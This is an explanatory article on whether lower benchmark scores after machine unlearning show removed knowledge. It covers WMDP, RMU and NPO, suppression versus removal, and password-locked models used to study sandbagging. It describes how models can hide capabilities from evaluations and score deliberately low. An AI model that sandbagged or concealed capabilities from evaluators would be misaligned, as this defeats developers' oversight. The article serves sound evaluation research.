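# The monotone-elicitation assumption: when a lower benchmark score does not show that an AI capability has been removed

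## How capabilities are taken out of models and how the result is tested

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make an AI model lose chosen knowledge, such as people's private data or technical information that could help with weapons. Developers usually test the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and count the unlearning as a success if the score on the unwanted subject falls. A lower score shows that the model gives fewer right answers to those questions in that format. To conclude that the model has less of the knowledge, one must also assume that it would do worse under more thorough kinds of questioning. This usually unstated premise can be called the monotone-elicitation assumption.

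### Weights, fine-tuning and elicitation

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output depends on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that developers adjust during training. At each step of training, an algorithm computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the real next token a low probability, and then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Facts and skills end up spread across the weights, so the model has no separate entry on smallpox, for example, that developers could delete.

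Fine-tuning is more training of this kind, done on an already trained model with much less text. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to make it refuse certain requests. Most unlearning is also fine-tuning, with an unusual loss function.

A capability is something a model knows or can do, whether or not a given test reveals it. Elicitation is any procedure for bringing a capability out, such as asking a plain question, wording the question cleverly, sampling a hundred answers, fine-tuning the model, or reading its internal states directly. Every measurement of a capability uses some form of elicitation, so a score always reflects both the model and the elicitation method.

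### Why developers want some knowledge gone

Privacy was the first motive for unlearning. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the case of Iruda, a chatbot that was the subject of a court case in 2021 after it generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. European data protection law gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased, and a company that has trained a model on that data cannot comply just by deleting a row in a database. Copyright is another motive. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, mentions the New York Times lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of training models on its articles.

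The most important safety reason for taking capabilities out of a model is to remove hazardous knowledge. The usual safeguard is refusal training, but users can often get around it with jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer what it would normally decline. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is a sturdier safeguard, because a successful jailbreak yields nothing useful if the model no longer has the knowledge. The argument is sound, provided the knowledge is really absent and the model isn't just failing to show it under ordinary questioning.

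### The usual test

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, became the standard test of whether hazardous knowledge has been removed from a model. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing weapons recipes, the writers asked about precursors to the dangerous material, its components and closely related topics. They also withheld 122 biosecurity questions that seemed too sensitive to publish and used them as a private check. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

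The testing software presents a question with four options, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as the answer. The model does not have to write a sentence or reason through a problem. Random guessing would score 25%, the chance level.

To call unlearning a success, Li and colleagues wanted accuracy on WMDP to fall toward that level while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, stayed where it was. The second condition rules out cheap solutions. A ruined model would also score 25% on WMDP. They applied their own method, RMU, to three open models of the time and obtained these accuracies, in percent, before and after:

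| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Chemistry knowledge was not targeted for removal because it was doubtful that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability, and Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%. Earlier methods did much worse on the same model. SSD, for example, lowered the biosecurity score only to 50.2% while reducing the MMLU score to 40.7%.

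These are historical figures from small models, but two details still matter. First, the scores after unlearning are near chance but not at it. Pure guessing on 1,273 questions would score within about 2.4 points of 25% about 95% of the time, so Zephyr's 31.2% is very unlikely to be luck. The excess could come from leftover knowledge. It could equally come from clues in the wording, or from general biology that lets a model rule out an implausible option, and it is not possible to tell which from the score alone. Second, the MMLU average held steady even though Zephyr's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on the exam's virology questions and from 65.0% to 45.0% on its computer security questions.

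Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They were more confident about low scores, writing that low-scoring models "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". This is hard to dispute for a model that never learned the subject, but it is a much stronger claim about a model trained specifically to do badly on it.

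*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this test. It supports a new unlearning method partly by reporting that the method gives lower WMDP accuracy than RMU, and slightly higher MMLU accuracy, on two small models, one of which is again Zephyr-7B.

### Raising the loss on the forget set

Unlearning methods generally start from a forget set, the text a model is meant to lose, and a retain set, the text it is meant to keep. For WMDP, the forget set consists of the research papers behind the biosecurity questions and passages on hacking from GitHub, while the retain set is ordinary text from Wikipedia. The benchmark questions are not used in training, so the result is a held-out score. According to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, most optimisation-based methods minimise a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss, and differ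 mainly in how they define the forget loss.

The oldest choice for language models is to run training backwards. Normal training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, which makes the text less and less probable. Jang and colleagues introduced the technique for chosen passages of text, using models of up to 2.7 billion weights. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen.

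Gradient ascent has an awkward flaw, which is that it has no natural place to stop. A probability can always go lower, so the loss can rise without limit, and examples that the model has already forgotten keep pushing on the weights as hard as before. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that a model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero under plain gradient ascent and that its output turned to gibberish. They proposed another forget loss, negative preference optimization or NPO:

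$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the probability that the current model gives to the unwanted answer $y$ divided by the probability that the original model gave it, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set, and $\beta$ controls how fast an example's effect on the weights fades as $r$ falls. For each example, the NPO gradient, the direction in which the weights move, is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two gradients are equal. With $\beta = 1$, the factor falls to about 0.18 once the answer is ten times less probable. At a hundred times less probable it is about 0.02, and the example barely changes the weights any further. In a simplified model,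 Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

Both losses depend only on the probabilities of particular outputs. A weight change that makes those outputs less likely lowers both losses, even if it leaves the model other ways to work out the answer.

### Scrambling internal representations

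RMU, which stands for representation misdirection for unlearning, ignores the outputs and works on the states in between. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, the model's internal representation of that text. RMU picks one layer and trains the model on a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2}_{\text{forget}} \; + \; \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h_{\text{old}}(x_r) \rVert^2}_{\text{retain}}.$$

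In the forget term, $x_f$ is text from the forget set, $h_{\text{new}}$ is the representation at the chosen layer of the model being trained, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a scale. Minimising this term pushes the representation of hazardous text toward a large, meaningless vector, so later layers receive something close to noise. The retain term penalises any difference between the representations of harmless text $x_r$ in the new model and in a frozen copy of the original. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term relative to the forget term.

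The first release of the method, then called CUT, steered representations along a direction meant to stand for a novice's lack of expertise. Li and colleagues found in further experiments that this direction contributed nothing and that the gain came from making the representations larger, so they replaced it with a random one.

Methods for taking a capability out of a model aim at either removal or suppression. After removal, the model could regain the capability only by learning it again. Suppression stops the capability from showing but leaves what underlies it in the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) treats these as different goals with very different consequences. Ren and colleagues sorted the published methods by intention, classing gradient ascent and NPO as removal and RMU as suppression, although RMU's inventors described it as a way to remove knowledge.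 Ren and colleagues also discuss recent evidence that many methods intended for removal may in practice only suppress. A developer who controls the original training can instead keep the relevant material out of the training data from the start.

### Likeness to a model that never saw the data

The standard preferred in the older literature is a comparison with a model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set, rather than a low benchmark score. The retrained model was not trained on that material, so a perfectly unlearned model should behave just like it. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the difference as the average squared difference between the two models' predictions over a set of test inputs, and require it to be below a small tolerance.

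This standard can contradict the benchmark test. When asked about a subject missing from its training data, a retrained model gives fluent wrong answers and sometimes guesses right, rather than producing gibberish. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent first moved a model closer to its retrained counterpart and then, as the model collapsed, far away from it. A test based only on low forget-set accuracy would have missed this later divergence.

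*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made it practical to compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data. It used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, fine-tuned a model on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data, and repeating a small fine-tuning run without a few of them takes little compute. For each question, *TOFU* computed the probability a model assigned to several false answers relative to a paraphrase of the true one. A statistical test then compared the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the model trained without the forgotten authors. None of the four baseline methods tested unlearned effectively. Zhang and colleagues later found that NPO with an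 added retain loss was the only method they could not statistically distinguish from retraining after forgetting 10% of the authors.

The retrained model rarely exists for large models and real hazards. A second full training run is expensive, and, as Xu and colleagues emphasise, a capability often has no identifiable set of source records. The ability to plan a cyberattack, for example, may draw on textbooks, forum posts and a lot of harmless code, and nobody can say which documents to leave out of the second run.

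There is also a theoretical obstacle to matching a retrained model. Developers train modern models in stages, and Yu and colleagues showed that the order of the stages affects what unlearning does. They applied the same gradient ascent to two copies of a linear model that had been trained on the same data in opposite orders. The copies' predictions diverged exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one copy could end up near any single retrained target. Training order also mattered in experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights, with both gradient ascent and NPO, and forgetting was generally slowest when the model had learned the material last. The proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone, so it does not apply to RMU or other methods with a retain term. However, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) concluded in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*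 that none of the method families they surveyed produces a model equivalent to a retrained one. Developers still use benchmark scores as the working standard, largely because they cannot afford a stricter test.

### Service access and open weights

The value of a low score also depends on who will query the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a service. An outsider can then send prompts, sample many answers, perhaps see some token probabilities, and in some cases pay for fine-tuning that the company runs. The company can monitor and filter this traffic. It can also apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning, just before the model is deployed, which Li and colleagues had in mind when they designed RMU. They also suggested that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved users such as virologists and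 security professionals, since much of this knowledge has legitimate uses.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its internal states at every layer, round or delete weights, and fine-tune it on any text for as long as their budget lasts. No company can notice this or withdraw the file. Shankar and colleagues observe that most published evaluations of unlearning nevertheless assume an adversary who can only send queries. Li and colleagues did run one experiment that assumed access to the weights. They applied their unlearning method, RMU, to an open model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set. Its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered, and they stated that RMU does not deal with the risk from released weights.

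## The assumption and the reasoning behind it

Mistral-7B's low score after RMU and its recovered score after fine-tuning were both accurate, but they came from different elicitations. $S(M, e)$ denotes the score of model $M$ under elicitation $e$. In the usual test, $e$ is WMDP's multiple-choice format. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, calls a capability claim that omits the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

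The capability, $C(M)$, is harder to define. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it). A developer who has just made a model unlearn a subject wants to know about the model's competence, but a benchmark measures only performance.

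### Four claims that come apart

Anyone who reads a low score as proof of removal relies on one or more of these claims, often without separating them:

| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Less capability lowers the score | If $M'$ differs from $M$ only in having $C(M') < C(M)$, then $S(M', e) < S(M, e)$ |
| A lower score implies less capability | If $S(M', e) < S(M, e)$, then $C(M') < C(M)$ |
| Two models keep the same order | If $S(M', e) < S(M, e)$, then $S(M', e') < S(M, e')$ for every other elicitation $e'$ |
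| More effort never lowers the score | If $e'$ adds effort to $e$, then $S(M, e') \geq S(M, e)$ |

If less capability lowers the score, a developer can tell when unlearning has failed, because an unchanged score means the knowledge is very probably still there. To conclude that unlearning worked, the developer needs the converse, that a lower score implies less capability. The converse doesn't follow, since something other than lost knowledge may have lowered the score.

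Papers on unlearning often describe their metric in a way that assumes a lower score means more forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) states that "Lower accuracy implies more successful forgetting", and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) states that a lower WMDP accuracy "indicates a stronger unlearning effect". By contrast, *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) explicitly calls it an "underlying assumption" that a model which has unlearned a subject will guess at random, and therefore treats accuracy near 25% as success.

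*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported lower WMDP accuracy for its unlearning method than for RMU. This makes its method the better safeguard only if the model that scored lower on four-option questions also scores lower when someone tries harder to draw the knowledge out of both models. The monotone-elicitation assumption is that a lower standard score means both less capability and a lower score under any stronger elicitation.

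The assumption does not require that more effort never lowers the score, which is false anyway. A badly chosen set of worked examples can confuse a small model. A tester can get around this by keeping the best result so far,

$$S^*(M, E) = \max_{e \in E} S(M, e),$$

which cannot fall as the set $E$ of attempted elicitations grows, although random luck in many attempts can push it a little too high. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model safety testing in much this way. Their estimate of how dangerous a system is equals the highest level that any test has detected, and they assume that tests for levels beyond the system's true one always fail. The estimate can then be too low but never too high.

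### A worked example

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and expresses an answer it knows with probability $r$. In all other cases it guesses among the four options. Its expected score is $kr + 0.25(1 - kr)$, or

$$S = 0.25 + 0.75\,kr.$$

Here $k$ stands for the capability, while $r$ depends on both the model and the elicitation. Compare an original model with two unlearned ones:

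| Model | $k$ | $r$ in the standard test | Standard score | Score under stronger elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Unlearned by removal | 0.04 | 1 | 28% | 28% |
| Unlearned by suppression | 0.6 | 1/15 | 28% | 65.5%, if $r$ rises to 0.9 |

The standard test cannot distinguish the two unlearned models. Stronger elicitation can, because it raises the score of the suppressed model, which still has much of the capability. The standard test already elicits everything left in the model unlearned by removal, so that model cannot score above 28% unless someone trains it on the material again.

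In this example, less capability always lowers the score as long as $r$ stays fixed, and more effort never lowers it. But a lower score does not imply less capability, since the suppressed model scores 42 points below the original and has the same capability. The ranking of two models can also flip when the elicitation changes. Another unlearned model, with $k = 0.08$ and $r = 1$, scores 31% on the standard test. The suppressed model scores three points lower than that, so it looks safer, but it scores 34.5 points higher than the unlearned model under the stronger elicitation.

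The suppressed model's 65.5% is still below the original's 70%, so a developer could correctly report that unlearning had lowered the score under both elicitations, even though the model had regained 37.5 of the 42 lost points. Showing that the unlearned model consistently scores below the original is therefore not enough for a safety claim, which requires an upper limit on the unlearned model's score.

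RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, so by the same arithmetic $kr$ fell from 0.52 to 0.08. If the original model expressed all its knowledge and RMU added none, the unlearned model could have retained 8% of the answers and expressed them all, retained 52% and expressed about one in six, or fallen anywhere in between.

The 25% floor is also an idealisation. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biosecurity questions. Someone who knew no biology but always picked the longest option would score 42%, and the formula would put their knowledge at 23% of the answers. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget set for longer keywords from the correct answers and found matches for 92.9% of biosecurity questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions. Many of the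 matches were coincidental. A model that had never seen the forget set could still know many of the answers from elsewhere, so 25% is not necessarily the right target even for perfect removal.

### Scores below chance

A score can also be suspiciously low. On WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions, the standard error of pure guessing is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1987}} \approx 0.0097,$$

or about one percentage point. A score of 20% is therefore about five standard errors below chance, which pure guessing would produce less than once in a million tests. A model that misses this consistently is making choices that depend on something connected with the right answer.

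In the simplest case, the model can identify the right answer on a share $k$ of the questions, never picks it on those, and picks at random on the rest. Its score is $0.25(1 - k)$, so a score of 20% means that $k = 0.2$. If it avoids the right answer only some of the time, $k$ must be larger. This model can therefore identify at least five times as many right answers as the one that scored 28% after removal. Each further answer it could identify would lower its score, so even the claim that less capability lowers the score fails here.

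A model can score well below chance without intending to, because gradient ascent keeps making the forgotten text less probable, until it is less probable than it would be for a model that never learned it. Such a score is evidence of knowledge but not proof, because other explanations have to be ruled out first. A broken model that always answers A will score 20% if A is the right letter for 20% of the questions, and shuffling the options would reveal this. A model might also hold a common misconception and keep choosing the same tempting wrong answers, which is harder to check.

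Psychologists have long used the same reasoning to catch people who fake memory loss or blindness. In a forced choice test, the examinee chooses between a right and a wrong answer many times. Someone with a real impairment gets about half right, while many fakers avoid the right answer too often and score below chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that checking for below-chance scores catches only 40% to 60% of fakers in laboratory studies, because 45% to 50% of them deliberately mix right and wrong answers.

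Their own experiment focused on people who mix right and wrong answers. They asked students with normal colour vision to fake red-green blindness, and 37 took the standard version of the test, picking the green square out of a pair 100 times. The number of correct answers barely separated them from simulated colour-blind examinees (the area under the curve was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). When asked to answer honestly, they all picked the green square every time. So someone with complete ability can score at chance, and a score below chance can be a sign of retained knowledge. Metrics that count every further drop in accuracy as better forgetting, even below 25%, don't account for either possibility.

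### Why the assumption is reasonable for ordinary models

Developers have good reasons to use benchmark scores, since fixed tests are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and every model goes through the same procedure. No test can cover every way of eliciting a capability, so a critic can always object that the tester should have tried harder. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls it a commonplace that tests give only a lower bound on capability. If that alone discredited a low score, nobody could report that a model was bad at a task.

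There is also evidence that scores reflect a real underlying ability. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model on the same examples for each benchmark. They used Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) to measure how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. After fine-tuning, average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with improvement in 274 of the 276 pairs, and a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores. If one factor mostly determines how well a model can do, a single, easily obtained score is a decent guide to the model's ability.

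In the same experiment, fine-tuning the models raised tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in opposite orders about 24% of the time before fine-tuning and still did so about 12% of the time afterward. Fine-tuning is itself a stronger elicitation, so $r$ evidently differs among ordinary models too. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found the same pattern on two mathematics benchmarks using reinforcement learning at test time. It did so without a separate set of training examples, so it is less likely that the fine-tuning data simply taught the models the material.

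On complicated tasks, $r$ can be very low even when no one has tried to lower it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of software flaw) in a security benchmark. With better scaffolding (the tools and instructions built around a model), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Multiple-choice questions leave less room for such jumps, but even there the standard score is an imperfect measure of capability.

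### How suppression breaks the comparison

The case for the assumption rests on ordinary models, and none of the 61 models in the ranking experiment had been trained to lose knowledge. To do well in ordinary training, a model must both have the knowledge and express it, so $k$ and $r$ tend to rise together, and differences in score mostly reflect differences in $k$. Gradient ascent and NPO can meet their training objective by lowering either $k$ or $r$, so a lower score afterward may reflect a fall in $r$ alone. This gives the developer a specific reason to doubt the score, which is more serious than the general objection that nobody can test everything.

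*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) demonstrates this with a filter placed in front of an unmodified model. When the filter caught a hazardous question, the system told the model to give a random wrong answer. WMDP accuracy came within 2% of that of the unlearning method SSD in every category. SSD is a weak comparison, since it lowered biosecurity scores much less than RMU did. Still, the score fell even though the model's weights, and therefore $k$, had not changed.

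Whether such a drop in score matters depends on what counts as the model. Mahran distinguishes the bare model from the deployed system, which includes the prompt template and tools. A filter limits what customers can get from the deployed system, and a benchmark can legitimately measure that. But someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

More detailed questioning only partly answers the objection. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, wrote roughly 34,000 questions on cyberattack techniques and used methods from educational testing to estimate how well unlearned models had mastered each area. One of their mastery estimates correlated with plain accuracy at 0.93. This doesn't establish that accuracy measures what an unlearned model knows, because both figures come from the same answers and a fall in $r$ lowers both. The detailed estimates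 do show uneven forgetting. Gradient ascent and NPO produced similar drops in accuracy, but mastery of some areas, such as reconnaissance, survived, so a single $k$ can hide a dangerous capability that remains.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) sensibly argues that output scores remain useful for measuring what a model reveals to outsiders who can only query it, but cannot be the only sign of success when the goal is to remove the influence of the forget set.

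### Information depends on who is reading

Information theory offers a more exact way to say that a model contains knowledge which a given test fails to bring out. Claude Shannon's original theory measures how much one thing reveals about another, but it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, an intercepted encrypted message reveals the enemy's plans as fully as the plain text does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that depends on a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed readers. A reader is a function that takes in data and gives a probability to each possible answer.

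Let $X$ be the data and $Y$ the right answer. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the average loss of the best reader in the set,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

and the usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces that uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

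The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the reader sees nothing. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, usable information equals Shannon's.

To apply this to unlearning, let $X$ be what a model reveals, $Y$ the right letter on a four-option question, and $\mathcal{V}$ the elicitations that someone can run. Suppose an unlearned model always gives the letter after the right one, with A following D, so it scores 0%. If a reader can only take the letter at face value or ignore it, ignoring it is best, and the usable information is zero. If the reader can also step back one letter, it is right every time, and the usable information from the same model rises to 2 bits, the maximum for four equally likely options. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this kind of processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

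Xu, Zhao and colleagues proved that adding readers never increases the uncertainty, whether or not the readers see $X$. Usable information is the uncertainty without $X$ minus the uncertainty with it, so adding readers does not always increase it. But usable information never shrinks if the uncertainty without $X$ stays the same, as it does for four equally likely letters when every set of readers includes plain guessing. In that case, if a wide set of readers gets no usable information from a model, a narrower set within it gets none either. A developer who infers from one benchmark that a capability has been removed is reasoning in the opposite direction, from a narrow set to a wide one.

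Some researchers have widened the set a little. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* also trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the unlearned model's logits, and required that classifier to do no better than chance. Readers with access to the weights can also examine the hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives separate bounds on how much information about the sensitive content remains in the output and in the hidden states. Making the final stage of the model insensitive to that content can reduce the information in the output to very little, but the amount in the hidden states depends only on the earlier layers.

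A stable order among unlearned models looks unlikely given a result by the statistician David Blackwell, which Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) use in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. Blackwell showed that information source A is at least as useful as source B for every possible decision exactly when someone who has A could imitate B by adding noise. Most pairs of sources fail this condition in both directions, so each is better for some purposes. There is no general reason to expect two unlearning methods, which damage a model in different ways, to keep the same order under every elicitation. Relearning tests can show whether they do in practice.

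A high score from a very powerful reader doesn't always show that the knowledge was in the model, because the reader may bring its own knowledge. Someone with a biology degree can answer the questions without the model, and fine-tuning may teach a model material that it had really lost. Suppression can also be effective. Encryption is one example, because no realistic reader can undo it without the key. Cryptographers have well-studied reasons to expect that, whereas neither the NPO loss nor the RMU loss contains any term that makes recovery difficult.

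### When failed elicitation is good evidence

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses, for dangerous-capability testing in general, how hard evaluators must try to bring out a capability before failure counts as evidence that it isn't there. Evaluators choose simpler stand-ins for a dangerous task and try to get the model to do them. If they can't, they implicitly assume that the model is unlikely to have the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart call one of the premises behind this assumption "adequate capability elicitation", and they want regulators to require developers to state and justify it.

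They think the premise may be justifiable when the concern is misuse by people, if the evaluators have an advantage over the attackers. For example, evaluators might fine-tune the model and work with a version that has had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access through a service. That advantage largely disappears if the weights are public or stolen. The premise is even harder to justify when the concern is what a model might do on its own, because evaluators must then get close to the true limit of its abilities, and the model might deliberately underperform.

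Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on a model's performance in a particular deployment. This definition conflicts less than it seems to with Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all, because for misuse the bound covers only what certain people could get out of the model. Evaluators stand in for those people, and the bound holds if the evaluators are at least as capable. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. In terms of usable information, the evaluators' set of readers must contain the attackers' set.

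The WMDP test does not come close to meeting this condition. It only checks which answer letter the model rates most probable, and any attacker can do that and much more. Open weights also make the condition harder to meet, because elicitation methods improve after release. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. Only a company that keeps its weights secure can repeat its tests as new methods appear and still act on the results.

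Fine-tuning is among the strongest elicitation methods that evaluators can use. According to Redwood Research, for it to work, whatever makes the model underperform on the test must also make it underperform on the training examples, and the training signal must penalise that underperformance. A simple habit such as refusing should then disappear after very few examples. If the training examples are too similar to the test, the model may learn the skill from them instead of revealing that it already had it. The model may also keep underperforming on the test if the examples are too different. Redwood Research suggests checking an elicitation method on models that developers have deliberately made to underperform, because the developers then know what performance it should recover. This check can confirm recovery only up to a level of performance that someone has already observed.

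## Experiments with capabilities hidden on purpose

Redwood Research suggests checking elicitation methods on models made to underperform. This requires a hidden skill that researchers can switch on, so they train a model to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. The model's score with the password shows that it has the skill, and researchers can then test which methods recover the skill without the password. Concern about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, prompted most of this work, but the design can be used to study any suppressed capability.

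### The miss rate of an elicitation

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, score an elicitation by the share of the hidden performance that it brings back:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{elicited}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}} - S_{\text{locked}}}.$$

An elicitation that changes nothing has $R = 0$, and one that does as well as the password has $R = 1$. In the earlier formula, $S = 0.25 + 0.75\,kr$, the password changes the prompt but not the weights, so the knowledge $k$ is the same in all three scores and cancels:

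$$R = \frac{r_{\text{elicited}} - r_{\text{locked}}}{r_{\text{password}} - r_{\text{locked}}}.$$

So $R$ depends only on how readily the model's knowledge shows up in its output. The cancellation fails if the elicitation adds knowledge, as fine-tuning may.

The miss rate of an elicitation is the share of models with a known hidden capability in which $R$ stays below some threshold. Tan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7. They made 48 test models from three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and hid the ability to answer school science questions in four ways. Their elicitation edited the model's internal state at a single layer. In the 33 models where the ability was hidden by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, $R$ reached the threshold in 28, with a median of 0.96, so the miss rate was 15%. The edit failed in all of the other 15 models, with a median $R$ of about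 zero. In those models the ability was hidden by a more robust method based on circuit breaking, which, like RMU, acts on internal representations.

The difference affects how much a tester can learn from a failed elicitation. Suppose a tester starts out thinking a capability is as likely to be present as absent, and uses an elicitation method that gives no false positives. If the method has miss rate $m$ and finds nothing, the probability that the capability is present anyway is $m/(1+m)$. That is 13% for a miss rate of 15%. For a miss rate of 100% it is still 50%, so the tester has learned nothing.

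Pooling all 48 models would give a miss rate of 42%, but that mostly reflects how many models of each kind the researchers chose to build. The 15% rate for the 33 models is also rough. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 31% if the models were independent, but they come from only three original models. More effort did not reliably help, and in 11 of the 33 models, making the edit at many layers recovered less of the capability than making it at one.

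### How few demonstrations were enough

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. The researchers locked models with about 7 billion weights on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Without the password, each locked model imitated a much weaker one, which for most tasks had a billion weights. To a tester, the locked model looked like an ordinary model that was bad at the task.

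Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is one letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest this is because a single letter carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

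Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. Recovery across MMLU subjects was less even. A few examples from one area can hardly teach a model the rest of mathematics, so this broad improvement suggests that the model recovered existing capabilities rather than learning new ones.

Fine-tuning recovered only part of the hidden capability when the demonstrations were poor. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, scored higher than Llama-7B but well below their own score with the password, no matter how many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for hazardous abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, a gap remained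 even after training on good reference answers. It closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had been trained to imitate, so the gap probably arose because the locked model could not copy the reference answers well.

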